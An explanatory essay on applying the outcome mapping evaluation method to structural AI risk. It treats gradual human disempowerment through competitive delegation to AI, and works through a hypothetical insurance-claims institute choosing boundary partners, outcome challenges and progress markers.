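# Outcome mapping applied to structural AI risk

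## Outcome mapping and the problem of competitive delegation

Outcome mapping is a method of planning, monitoring and evaluation from international development. A team that uses it defines its results as changes in the behaviour of the people and organisations it works with directly, rather than as the larger changes in the world that may follow years later. Structural AI risk arises from how AI changes incentives and relations among many actors, rather than from a single accident or misuse. The two ideas come from separate literatures, but combining them is useful because papers on structural AI risk tend to describe processes that nobody controls, and a reader who wants to act on one of them may not know whose behaviour would have to change.

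*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each, without any machine seizing power. It offers some proposals but concedes that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit later described how specialists responded to the argument. When he said that automation could strip people of economic power, they answered that the state would redistribute. When he said that states might lose their reasons to care about citizens, they pointed to culture and democratic institutions. When he raised worries about culture, they pointed back to economics or governance. He grants that each answer is reasonable alone, but together they leave each domain relying on another to solve the problem.

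A hypothetical institute with eight staff and a three-year grant wants people to keep real authority over insurance and benefit claims. It works with two AI developers, twelve insurers, four public agencies and three professional bodies. Its staff could agree with everything in *Gradual Disempowerment* and still not know what to ask an insurer's head of claims to do.

### Where the method came from, and why it does not measure impact

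Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), which funds research in poorer countries, had a related difficulty in the 1990s. Its donors and managers wanted to know what the research had achieved, but many other people had usually contributed to the results. IDRC's Evaluation Unit turned to Barry Kibel of the Pacific Institute for Research and Evaluation, whose approach, Outcome Engineering, helped American social services report to their funders while improving their work. IDRC changed the unit of analysis from individual clients to groups, organisations and networks, and tried out the adapted method with a rural foundation in Senegal, an economic development project in Nagaland, India, and the secretariat of a forestry network in Canada. *Outcome Mapping* (Earl, Carden and Smutylo, 2001) then set out the method as a manual.

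The manual opens by arguing against judging a programme by its impact. A "programme" here is the team or organisation trying to bring about change. Development agencies use "impact" to mean significant, lasting improvements in the lives of large numbers of people. To prove impact, an agency has to isolate the factors that caused the improvement and attribute them to its own activities. Earl and colleagues found few good examples of anyone doing this. They write that research improves lives through "long, busy, discontinuous pathways", and that tracing these is unreliable at best.

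Their complaint goes beyond measurement. A causal chain from project to result leaves out the ministries, communities and other donors who act at the same time. Heavy planning paperwork drives out the shared purpose and risk-taking on which partnerships depend. Impact often comes after the grant has ended, so a funder who insists on seeing it in the final report pushes programmes towards small, safe goals. Even a real success can later erode for reasons unrelated to the programme.

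Successful programmes also face a paradox about credit. At the start, an outside programme controls the budget, the design, the choice of partners and the timing. Once activities begin, local people take over more of the decisions, and their role has to become dominant for the benefits to last. A successful programme therefore has little and shrinking influence by the time impact appears, which is exactly when its donor wants it to claim the result. Decisive influence at that stage would suggest that the programme had never handed over control. The same holds for the invented institute. If people still have authority over claims in ten years' time, it will be because insurers, agencies and professions maintained that authority long after the grant ran out.

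The manual gives the example of a programme that installs filters to provide communities with clean water. A conventional evaluator counts the filters and measures contaminants before and after. Because water does not stay clean by itself, an evaluator using outcome mapping looks at whether the people responsible for it check contaminant levels, change the filters and call in experts when they need them. Measuring contaminants is still useful, since Earl and colleagues intend their method to supplement measures of well-being, not to replace them.

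A sceptic might suspect that an agency prefers outcome mapping because it struggles to show impact and the method does not require it to. Earl and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They deny that they are settling for easier, less important results, because large improvements cannot happen or last without small and often subtle changes in what people do. They also keep impact as a "guiding light" and a test of whether the work is relevant, but they do not measure performance by it. The drawback is that the connection between behaviour and impact becomes, in their words, "rational, not empirical". For water filters the reasoning is short, because a filter that nobody changes will stop working. The reasoning from an insurer's claims desk to humanity's influence over the economy is much longer, and a programme could be right about every link close to its own work and still be wrong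 about the rest.

### Stages, steps and core concepts

Earl and colleagues divide outcome mapping into three stages and twelve steps, which a team works through in a facilitated workshop of about three days.

| Stage | Step | What the programme sets down |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional design | 1. Vision | The large-scale change it hopes to see, which lies beyond its own power |
| | 2. Mission | How it will contribute to the vision |
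| | 3. Boundary partners | The people, groups and organisations it works with directly and can hope to influence but does not control |
| | 4. Outcome challenges | How each partner would behave if the programme were extremely successful |
| | 5. Progress markers | Observable steps towards that behaviour, graded as what one would expect, like or love to see |
| | 6. Strategy maps | The kinds of action it will use to influence each partner |
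| | 7. Organisational practices | How the programme itself will work and adapt |
| Outcome and performance monitoring | 8. Monitoring priorities | What it will follow, given limited time |
| | 9. Outcome journal | Which progress markers partners have met, and on what evidence |
| | 10. Strategy journal | What the programme did to support the change |
| | 11. Performance journal | How well it functioned as an organisation |
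| Evaluation planning | 12. Evaluation plan | Which strategy, issue or relationship deserves a deeper study |

The three journals run in parallel so that, if a partner has not changed, the team can check whether its own strategy failed or was never carried out. These two findings call for different responses.

In outcome mapping, an outcome is a change in the behaviour, relationships, activities or actions of a boundary partner. If the invented institute runs a workshop for insurers, the workshop is the institute's own activity, so it is not an outcome however well it goes. If an insurer then gives its claims handlers the power to overturn an AI system's decision, and they use it, that is an outcome. A society in which people keep their influence over the economy is a state of the world, so it belongs in the vision.

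BetterEvaluation's *Outcome Mapping*, an overview by an online library of evaluation methods, describes three spheres. A programme controls its own staff, money and activities. It can influence its boundary partners. The third is a sphere of concern, where the programme wants change but can achieve it only through what those partners do. Earl and colleagues stress that the partners control change in the middle sphere, while the programme gives them access to resources, ideas or opportunities for a limited time.

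A programme therefore claims a contribution and never sole credit. Suppose one of the twelve insurers brings back human review of rejected claims after a lawsuit, a letter from its regulator and two meetings with the institute. The institute would record the change, describe its own part and name the other pressures. This is more honest than claiming the result, but almost any programme could say it contributed to almost any change it was near, so the claim's credibility depends heavily on careful journal records of who did what and when.

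The method has since become more flexible. The volunteer stewards of the Outcome Mapping Learning Community, a network of nearly 2,000 members in 127 countries, reviewed it in *20 years of Outcome Mapping* (2021). They kept the definition of outcomes as behaviour, the sphere of influence, the focus on contribution rather than attribution, and the practice of setting a programme's boundaries by naming actors. They also kept three principles, among them the premise that social change depends on changes in human behaviour. The twelve steps remain as a framework, but a team can use all or some of them, and the stewards warn against treating them as a recipe. Teams now use progress markers as guides and revise them as they learn. Many practitioners now say "partners", "change agents" or "social actors", because "boundary partner" puzzles newcomers. The stewards put much more weight on equity and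 on who holds power, and BetterEvaluation traces this emphasis into OM+, a 2023 extension of the method. Practitioners also combine outcome mapping with other methods, such as Outcome Harvesting, in which evaluators collect changes that have already happened and work backwards to what may have contributed to them.

For structural risks, the most useful addition to the method is a new first step, in which the team now maps the system's actors and their roles, relationships and motives before choosing partners. An insurer's willingness to keep people in charge depends partly on what eleven competitors are doing, and a team that looked only at its own partners would miss this. The evidence in the 2021 review that the method works is mostly testimony. In a 2014 study by the same community, practitioners reported more trust among partners and more learning about their context. This is encouraging,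 but it is not a comparison with programmes planned in other ways.

### What makes a risk structural

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) first set out the structural perspective in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts at the time divided the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody applies it unethically, and accident, where a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Both categories focus on the last step in a causal chain. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look earlier in the chain, at how a technology shapes the environment in which people make decisions. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War, which ran as intended and was not misused. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one reading, which historians still dispute, this helped to bring on the war.

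Existing structures also influence how AI systems behave. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better engineers might have helped, and so would weaker incentives to take the risk.

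Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a rough test for telling the perspectives apart. In a case of misuse or accident, a single agent could have made harm much less likely by behaving differently. In many structural cases, they argue, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may help more to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. This poses a difficulty for outcome mapping, which proceeds partner by partner. But their remedy still involves changing behaviour, since they call for "shifting people's behavior in a coordinated way" through norms and institutions that bind competitors together.

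### How competition drives delegation

Gradual disempowerment is a structural risk on the largest scale. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI can supply the labour and the thinking, the systems no longer depend on people, and deliberate control weakens too, since a strike by workers whom nobody needs has no force. Kulveit and colleagues hypothesise that this could continue until people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), appeared at the International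 Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, which argues for a view and does not report a measurement.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how competition could push firms to give up human oversight. AI systems become able to make some business decisions faster or better than staff can; the paper's examples are investment, supply chains, resource allocation and reading market trends. Firms that let the systems decide gain an advantage, but to get all of it they have to hand over authority as well as routine tasks. Close human oversight is then both a safeguard and a delay that some rivals no longer accept. Firms that keep it fall behind, perhaps so far that they can no longer compete, and they either relax their oversight or lose their place to firms that have done so. The industry would end up without people in charge even if every manager had preferred to keep them. Kulveit and colleagues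 stress that none of this requires a scheme by anyone, human or machine.

Competitive delegation here means that rival organisations hand decisions to AI because any that hold back lose ground. Other incentives add to this pressure. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employment also carries taxes and legal duties that largely don't apply to AI. Once firms and individuals expect a skill to be automated, they stop investing in it, so human workers become less capable at it before AI has fully replaced them. States face similar pressure, because a country that relies on people for defence or economic planning may fall behind one that does not.

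The argument depends on two conditions that will not hold everywhere. AI decisions must be better in a way that wins customers or capital, and oversight must be a burden that rivals can avoid. If the law required every insurer to have a person make each decision to reject a claim, no insurer would gain an edge by leaving the person out. Public agencies fit the argument less well because no competitor can take a benefit office's claimants. The pressure on them is more likely to come from budgets and backlogs, and Kulveit and colleagues list administrative efficiency as a separate incentive for states.

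The clearest current case of competitive delegation is the AI industry. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes how the leading developers are delegating their own research to AI agents, and explains the growing pressure to do so with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If people perform a share *h* of a process and automation makes the rest almost instantaneous, the whole process can run at most 1/*h* times as fast as before. Cutting the human share from 50% to 40% raises that ceiling from 2 to 2.5 times the original speed, while cutting it from 20% to 10% raises the ceiling from 5 to 10 times. So the more a developer has already delegated, the more potential speed it gives up by keeping people in the remaining steps.

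The figures that Pistillo and colleagues collect fit this picture. At Anthropic, AI agents write more than 90% of the code, and the share of research and development work that they lead rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. Sessions of its Claude model spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. People review less than 0.01% of what the agents do, though they still set the direction and make the major decisions on training and release. The figures come from what companies chose to disclose, and each company used its own metrics. Speed also matters unusually much in the AI industry, so the figures are weak evidence of how quickly an insurer would come under the same competitive pressure.

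*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents an economic model of a similar trap. Each firm gains by automating, but no single firm accounts for the consumer demand that they all destroy together. In the model, the problem is worst in fragmented industries that use highly capable AI, not among dominant technology firms, which should interest anyone who works with twelve competing insurers. The model is deliberately simple, with one sector, one period and identical firms. It lends support to the logic of the trap, but because it concerns jobs and demand, it leaves open whether firms would give up human authority over decisions in the same way.

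Expert opinion offers some guidance on who should act but does not settle the question. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists over three rounds. The panel placed competitive dynamics (races among developers or states) among the five most severe of 24 risks. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if current practice continues, and 7% if governments and organisations take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. These estimates are beliefs rather than observed frequencies, but the gap between them suggests that the panel thought action would help. They assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues add that these actors face competitive pressure against precaution.

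Outcome mapping is useful here because "developers" and "governments" are still categories. The diagnosis describes a state of the world in which people lose influence as rivals delegate. A team using the method has to restate it as a question about who would act differently and what an observer would then see. For the invented institute, "strict oversight becomes a disadvantage" turns into questions about how insurance claims are handled. Somebody at each insurer decides how many minutes a handler may spend on a file. Somebody at each agency signs the contract that sets what the software may settle without a person, and somebody at each developer decides whether a handler can see why the software recommended a refusal. A professional body can say whether members may put their names to decisions they had no time to read. The institute can meet these people, and their conduct can change within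 three years. Humanity's influence over the economy stays in the vision, where it guides the choice of partners but is not used to assess the institute's eight staff. The restatement does not remove Zwetsloot and Dafoe's difficulty, since a single insurer that gives its handlers more time may lose business to the other eleven.

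## Deciding whether the method suits and choosing boundary partners

A team that has restated competitive delegation as a question about people's conduct still has to decide whether to use outcome mapping, which Earl and colleagues warn does not suit every programme. The team should already have chosen its strategic direction and be able to name the partners whose behaviour it hopes to influence. Its managers and donors should accept results that come largely from self-assessment, since the team and its partners supply most of the data. Earl and colleagues advise settling this before the work begins. The method also takes time after the design workshop. One person spends about a day on each monitoring session and every colleague gives a few hours, which is more than most small projects need.

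Outcome mapping cannot rank areas of work, compare the cost-effectiveness of two approaches, or test whether the chosen area was relevant. This matters for structural AI risk because many people who care about it are still deciding what to work on. A foundation choosing between competitive delegation and a military AI race between states would instead need expert surveys like the one by Saeri and colleagues, or its own estimates of how bad each risk is and how far money could change it. How easily a risk's partners can be listed is very weak evidence of how bad the risk is, so it is a tempting but poor reason to choose that risk. Insurers, for example, are easier to list than people who could slow a race between two governments.

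The direction also has to be specific enough. Earl and colleagues find that when it is too general, a team struggles to say who will change and how. "Preventing gradual disempowerment" is too general, while "keeping people's authority over insurance and benefit claims" is probably specific enough.

### From a diagnosis to people who decide

Published accounts of structural risk often don't identify specific actors. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) sets out a pathway to gradual loss of control in which AI systems gain general capabilities and displace human labour, and people lose autonomy. Chin argues that intervening early is hard because people mostly want capable AI, so much of the work has to happen later, in how society adopts the technology. This is a good reason to look beyond developers, but the pathway doesn't identify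 any decision-makers, so a team cannot yet choose a partner from it.

One way to continue is to ask, for each link, who would have to agree for it to happen. In competitive delegation, a developer offers to take over decisions, a deployer accepts, a procurer settles the terms, and a professional body influences what people in the trade consider acceptable. The table applies this to the diagnosis by Kulveit and colleagues, using an invented case of insurance and benefit claims.

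| Link in the diagnosis | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems can make some decisions faster or better than staff | A developer's product manager | Whether the system comes with a setting that closes claims without a person |
| Firms that delegate gain an advantage | An insurer's head of claims | Which kinds of claim to hand over, and when to take them back |
| To get the full advantage, organisations give up authority as well as routine work | A public agency's contract manager | Whether the agency can change the system's rules without the supplier's consent |
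| People stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace | A professional body's education committee | Whether trainees still learn to assess a claim unaided |
| Regulation falls behind the technology | Legislators and the insurance regulator | Which duties apply to automated decisions |
| Firms that resist lose their place to firms that do not | Customers, investors and rival insurers, each acting separately | No single decision |

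The last row should stay as it is. A team that put a convenient partner there would persuade itself that its partners cover the whole diagnosis when they cover only part of it.

The team also needs a way to tell harmful delegation from ordinary delegation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes "accumulated delegation", in which each handover may be reasonable but together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives. On this account, the existential danger is that people permanently lose the means of revision, not merely that an AI system performs a task they used to perform.

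*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in organisational decisions, draws on a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Formal authority is the official right to decide, whereas real authority belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. An AI system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though a manager still signs the decision. If a claims handler approves a refusal after seeing only the system's summary, the handler's authority may be only formal. The invented institute therefore cares about what handlers can see, question and reverse, since it would learn little from counting human signatures.

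### An objection to gradual scenarios

The first column of the table depends on Kulveit and colleagues' account, but Jedlička (2026) disputes whether that account contains enough social mechanism. *Why do we need social singularity?* examines it alongside a 2025 scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička welcomes the attention that both give to economics, culture and politics, but objects that technology still causes nearly all of the change. The only feedback loops in the two scenarios make the risk worse, and people appear as "relatively static onlookers".

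Jedlička argues that history gives little support to this picture. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12 and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and bargained for rules on AI. He also objects to the assumption that AI will roll out fairly uniformly. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws, labour protections and relations between state and industry, so AI will probably spread through them at different speeds and provoke different reactions. He expects the future to branch, with some paths ending in disempowerment and others in backlash, legal constraint or open conflict.

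Some of this criticism is too harsh. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and votes, and give a reason to expect these to weaken once institutions no longer need human labour. The machine-breakers' revolts don't refute that argument, because mill owners still needed workers. Jedlička also concedes that the direct effects of the revolts were often short-lived, and that a gradual slide could continue for a long time before anything interrupts it.

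Jedlička's point about missing actors is stronger, and is the one that matters for choosing partners. Kulveit and colleagues explain why a firm would delegate, but not who inside the firm decides or who might stop them. Jedlička does not fill this gap either. He acknowledges that he offers no systematic procedure for building scenarios, and the "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals" in his sketch of the future are political blocs rather than people in specific jobs. The diagnosis suggests where to look, but a team has to identify those people from its knowledge of one trade in one country.

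Jedlička's mechanisms can still help with the search. He cites the sociologist Robert Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, in which customers who believe their bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Heads of claims who believe their rivals have dropped human review might drop their own, even if the belief is false. A team should therefore find out where insurers get their ideas about one another, which might be consultants, conferences or the developer's sales staff. Jedlička also describes lock-in, where sunk costs and routine make an early choice hard to reverse, as with the width of railway tracks. Lock-in is a reason to reach the people who sign long contracts before they sign.

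### Rules for choosing partners

Under Earl and colleagues' rules, a programme must have direct contact with a boundary partner, have a realistic chance of influencing it, and want it to change. Organisations belong to the same type if the programme wants a similar change from all of them, so five farmer organisations in five provinces can count as a single type. A programme generally has no more than four or five types.

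If a workshop produces too many potential boundary partners, the facilitator asks where most of the effort and money will go, and sets aside anyone the team will not deal with directly. If it produces only one, the facilitator asks whether that partner could change without support from others. The team then writes a short profile of each type of partner, naming the people it already works with and those it needs to meet. For an insurer, this means finding out who runs claims, since the team will have to talk to individuals at the company.

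Practitioners have added a check on what partners already do. ODI's *Making Outcome Mapping Work* (2007), a digest of a year of discussions among users of the method, records the worry that outcome mapping does not explicitly assess existing behaviour. *Characterising Boundary Partners* (Nyangaga, 2014) therefore starts with each partner's current behaviour. Before asking an insurer to let its handlers overrule the system, the institute should learn how often they do so now. An insurer whose handlers already overrule it freely might be more useful as an example to the others than as a target for change.

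Some of the most important actors will not qualify as boundary partners because the programme has no direct contact with them. Earl and colleagues give the example of a rural development organisation that cannot influence the Minister of Finance but can influence farmer organisations, which can lobby the ministry. It therefore chooses the farmer organisations as boundary partners instead of the minister. This keeps the plan within the programme's sphere of influence, but farmer organisations have their own members to satisfy and may end up lobbying for something else.

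The ODI digest reports that newcomers often dislike the focus on partners because it seems to limit what their organisation can influence. The usual reply is that this focus directs effort to where it is most likely to work. That is reasonable, but less reassuring for structural risk, because the most powerful actors are often the ones a small programme is least likely to meet. A list of partners chosen for access can easily fill with friendly organisations that have little power. Earl and colleagues suggest sketching the partners' own boundary partners, which offers some protection. If a partner cannot affect anyone who matters to the vision, the team should reconsider including it. The Outcome Mapping Practitioner Guide's *Boundary Partners* treats hostile or unreachable actors as "future boundary partners who don't know it yet" and recommends reviewing the list periodically.

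Unlike boundary partners, strategic partners are actors the programme needs to work with but does not seek to change. Earl and colleagues expect other donors to fall into this group. A team can tell which kind of partner an actor is by trying to write down a new behaviour it wants from that actor. If it only wants the actor to carry on as before, the actor is a strategic partner.

### The invented claims institute

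The hypothetical institute can now list its boundary partners. Its direction is settled, and its funder has agreed to accept the institute's journals as the main evidence, with an outside evaluator in the final year.

Its staff begin by listing everyone whose actions might matter. The list includes the two AI developers, whose systems read claims and recommend decisions, and the twelve insurers, which handle most of the country's private claims. It also includes the four public agencies, which pay disability and housing benefits, and the three professional bodies, which represent claims handlers, actuaries and the doctors who assess disability. Staff then add the insurance regulator, a parliamentary committee, the insurers' investors, a charity that advises claimants and a university group that tests claims software.

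The institute first removes the investors from its list, because nobody there knows any of them or has much to offer them. The regulator and the committee matter a great deal, but the institute would be one of hundreds of respondents to their consultations. The professional bodies meet both regularly, so the institute will try to reach them through those bodies. The charity and the university group are strategic partners, because the institute wants the charity's evidence about refused claims and the university's test results, and does not need either group to behave differently.

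That leaves 21 organisations in four types. Insurers and agencies are separate types, although both buy and use AI, because the institute wants different things from them. It wants heads of claims at the insurers to give handlers the time and power to overturn a recommendation. It mainly wants the agencies to have contracts that leave them able to change a system or stop using it.

The professional bodies are also on the list for a structural reason. A standard that binds handlers at all twelve insurers would spread the cost of giving handlers more time, provided that the insurers cannot hire people outside the profession instead. The institute has found no similar remedy for the pressure that developers put on one another, and two developers are only a small part of their industry anyway.

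The institute's eight staff can only just cover four types of partner. Three work with the insurers, two with the agencies, one with the developers and one with the professional bodies, and the eighth is the director. Adding a fifth type would mean neglecting one of the four.

### How the list changes with the programme

"Boundary partner" describes an actor's relationship with a particular programme, so another programme with the same vision would have a different list. The table compares the institute with two more invented programmes.

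| Actor | Claims institute | Government AI institute | Trade union for claims staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Boundary partner | Boundary partner | Reached through employers |
| Insurers | Boundary partner | Reached through the regulator | Boundary partner |
| Public agencies | Boundary partner | Boundary partner | Boundary partner |
| Professional bodies | Boundary partner | Strategic partner | Strategic partner |
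| Insurance regulator | Reached through professional bodies | Boundary partner | Reached through a union federation |
| Workplace representatives | Not on the list | Not on the list | Boundary partner |

The government AI institute tests models, so it already deals with developers, and it can advise the agencies on what to buy. It has little reason to know individual heads of claims at insurers. The regulator does know them, and here the programme works with it directly as a boundary partner. If the regulator ran the programme, its legal powers would give it partial control over insurers, and the term "boundary partner" would fit them less well.

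The union bargains with insurers and agencies over staffing and working conditions, so it can ask for things the institute can only recommend. It seldom meets a developer, but it can press employers to demand changes from their suppliers. It lists its own workplace representatives as boundary partners because head office can train and support them but cannot make them raise AI in a negotiation.

### The European AI & Society Fund

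The European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from foundations to support public interest work on AI, is an example of a programme that acts through others. Since 2020 it has awarded €13.6 million to organisations in 27 countries, according to its *Standing up for safeguards* (2026). The Fund follows its own monitoring criteria and does not use the terms of outcome mapping, but they fit its work. It supports civil society groups, which try to influence members of the European Parliament and other officials who make the law. The groups are in the position of boundary partners, and the lawmakers are the partners' partners. Other foundations would normally count as strategic partners, but the Fund has a separate objective for philanthropy, which suggests that it wants to change them too.

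The European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023) covers 16 groups that began work in 2021. The Fund tracked whether groups understood AI's effects on the communities they represent and brought evidence of them into political debate. It also tracked whether groups had the skills for policy work and formed coalitions, and whether policymakers recognised their expertise and adopted their recommendations. In outcome mapping, bringing evidence and forming coalitions would count as outcomes because they are actions by the partners. Skills are a capacity that a group may not use. Adopting a recommendation is an action by a lawmaker, who is one step further from the Fund.

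All the groups reported new or larger capacity. Health Action International, which works on access to medicines, learned from other grantees how important the EU's proposed AI Act was and built an advocacy programme around it. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties hired a technology specialist, and the European Commission later corrected technical errors that the group had found. A campaign on migrants' rights brought together 200 organisations and academics. The European Parliament's 2023 position on the Act included many of the coalition's demands, among them bans on predictive policing and on real-time biometric identification in public spaces, and a requirement that organisations deploying high-risk systems carry out human rights assessments.

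The groups also reported that they had not won an outright ban on harmful systems used against migrants and had found the Council, which represents national governments, hard to approach. They said unplanned work against industry lobbying had taken time from their planned work. In an earlier mid-term summary, the European AI Fund, as it was then called, said that grantees struggled to identify the most effective points of intervention, so even full-time advocates can find it hard to work out who decides.

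Nearly all of this evidence comes from grantees writing to their funder, which gives them a reason to emphasize success. European Digital Rights, one of the coalition's coordinators, believes that none of the achievements would have happened without the coalition, but this cannot be tested. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the Act, gave some outside support to a more modest claim when he publicly acknowledged that two campaigns against facial recognition had played a role, although this too comes from the Fund's own report.

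The Parliament's position was also only a negotiating text. The Act passed in 2024, and late in 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The groups worked through 300 pages of technical proposals, and 470 organisations joined a wider protest against deregulation. In *EU: AI Omnibus deal lawmakers should reject a rollback of AI safeguards*, Amnesty International and three members of the 2023 cohort asked lawmakers to reject the text agreed in May 2026. They failed, and the amending regulation came into force on 27 July (*Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, a note by the law firm Cooley), six days before the rules for high-risk systems had been due to apply. Those rules will now apply from December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those embedded in products (*Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's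 diplomatic service, the EEAS).

The groups had done what the Fund hoped, but most of the high-risk rules they had worked for still did not apply. This gives the invented institute a reason not to choose partners who are useful only for influencing legislation. An agency can add a right to withdraw to its next contract, and a professional body can revise its code, without waiting until 2027.

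## Writing outcome challenges and progress markers

The hypothetical institute has chosen its four types of partner. For each type, it now writes an outcome challenge, which describes the ideal behaviour it hopes to see, and then the progress markers that lead towards that behaviour.

### The outcome challenge

Earl and colleagues supply a sentence for the team to complete. The programme "intends to see" a partner who does certain things, with every verb in the active present tense. For the insurers, the institute might write:

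> The institute intends to see insurers that give claims handlers enough time and information to judge each recommended refusal, let them overturn it without asking a supervisor, and take work back from the software when handlers find that it is refusing valid claims.

The outcome challenge covers several changes because they depend on one another. A handler who is allowed to overturn a refusal but has only four minutes for each file will rarely do so. The challenge also leaves out the institute's own workshops and reports. If it read "insurers that attend our training", the institute could largely meet it by organising training sessions.

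Earl and colleagues want each outcome challenge statement to be idealistic but realistic. To test this, the facilitator asks whether an insurer that did everything in the statement would be well placed to contribute to the vision and, if insurers are present, whether the statement makes sense to them. Once all the challenges are written, the facilitator reads them out together and asks whether the programme would have made its intended contribution if they were all achieved. If someone important is missing, the team adds them as a partner.

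### Progress markers

A progress marker describes who is doing what, and how. "Insurers improve oversight" names an actor but no recognisable action, whereas "Heads of claims let handlers overturn a refusal without a supervisor's approval" includes all three elements. If a marker would be hard to observe, the facilitator asks what the team would see if it visited the partner. An insurer may not let visitors see its work, so the institute should also ask which record or letter would show the change to an outsider.

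The team grades its markers by the depth of change they describe. "Expect to see" markers describe early responses to the programme's basic activities, such as heads of claims telling the institute how often handlers overturn the software. "Like to see" markers describe more active engagement, such as the change to supervisors' approval. "Love to see" markers describe a transformation, such as an insurer taking a whole category of claims back from the software. If partners often reach the "love to see" markers early on, the team has set them too low.

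Earl and colleagues recommend at most 15 markers for each challenge, since more would produce too much data. Their worksheet has room for four "expect to see" markers, eight "like to see" markers and three "love to see" markers. Dyer (2014), in *A checklist for Progress Markers*, explains that the middle grade is the largest because a programme concentrates its energy there and needs the detail. Her advice comes from a Tanzanian programme that supported civil society groups, and much of it corrects misreadings of the grades, such as treating them as short, medium and long term. "Expect to see" refers to changes that follow the programme's work, not to what was already happening before it began, and some teams prefer "start to see" for that reason. For example, if insurers already give their figures to anyone who asks, the institute learns nothing by recording that they did.

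Dyer also limits each set of markers to the partner's own conduct. Officials' markers can cover publishing documents and consulting citizens, but a marker about citizens holding officials to account belongs in the citizens' set. Likewise, "insurers tell claimants how to appeal" belongs in the insurers' set, but "claimants appeal more often" does not.

Teams can derive markers from the challenge in several ways. Deprez (2014), in *Three approaches to develop a set of relevant progress markers*, describes one in which participants write one marker per grade for each element of the challenge. He concedes that some people might find this artificial, and it usually produces too many markers, which the group then has to merge and cut. It would still suit the institute because it reveals any part of the challenge for which nobody can think of a first step.

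The institute also has to choose between one set of markers for all twelve insurers and a separate set for each. The Outcome Mapping Learning Community's *Progress Markers*, a page of its practitioner guide, explains that a team can write specific markers if it knows its partners well or if they differ little. The institute would probably begin with one shared set and adapt it as it learns how each insurer's claims department works.

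The programme and its partner have to agree on the markers, whether before, during or after the design workshop. Earl and colleagues argue that no successful programme tries to change its partners in ways they do not want, and that the two sides should resolve any fundamental differences. This advice is sound for a village water committee but carries a risk for competitive delegation. An insurer under pressure to cut costs will agree most readily to the markers that cost it least, so the institute should notice if all the agreed markers are about training.

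### Working without targets and deadlines

Outcome challenges usually contain no percentages or completion dates. Earl and colleagues worry that a team with numerical targets will pursue whatever is easiest to achieve and count, at the expense of deeper changes. They allow dates on some progress markers, but warn that outsiders often impose timelines that have little to do with the vision. If the institute asked insurers to have claims handlers overturn 10% of recommendations, a manager could meet the target by having them reverse trivial ones.

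Doing without targets has drawbacks, and they are greater for structural risk. When markers have no dates, a funder has no agreed point at which slow progress counts as failure. The number of partners that change also matters more than in many development programmes. If two of twelve insurers give handlers more time, the other ten may undercut them, but if eleven do, each faces much less pressure. An outcome challenge that describes only the quality of the change does not capture this difference.

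Some deadlines belong in the plan because they come from the partner's own calendar rather than from the grant. Suppose that two of the four agencies will sign new software contracts in the institute's second year. The signing date is then the deadline for any marker about the terms of those contracts, and if the institute misses it, the next chance may be five years away. Pistillo and colleagues' figures from Anthropic show how far delegation can move in just six months, at least in the AI industry.

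A programme can also keep its targets in a separate document. *Strengthening civil society in Tanzania* (Hearn and Mapunda, 2012) describes how the programme behind Dyer's checklist, funded by the British government, kept its logframe, a planning table that sets out results at each level with their indicators, and used outcome mapping to follow the changes in behaviour on which those results depended. A nutrition project in Malawi did something similar, according to the Outcome Mapping Learning Community's *Building progress markers into a logical model framework*. It took its formal indicators from World Health Organization standards for child nutrition, and a set of progress markers for each partner helped staff monitor who was contributing. The institute could likewise use a table for its funder to report how many insurers have changed, without writing "nine of twelve" into the challenge.

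### A study of 32 sets of markers

The three grades are loose, and two people can easily disagree about whether a change is one they would "like to see" or "love to see". In *A Complementary Approach to Developing Progress Markers*, Nyangaga and Schaeffer (2011) looked for a firmer way to grade changes. With a grant from the Outcome Mapping Learning Community, they invited projects to share their markers through a questionnaire and telephone conversations, and added some from their own case reports. This gave them 32 sets from 13 projects.

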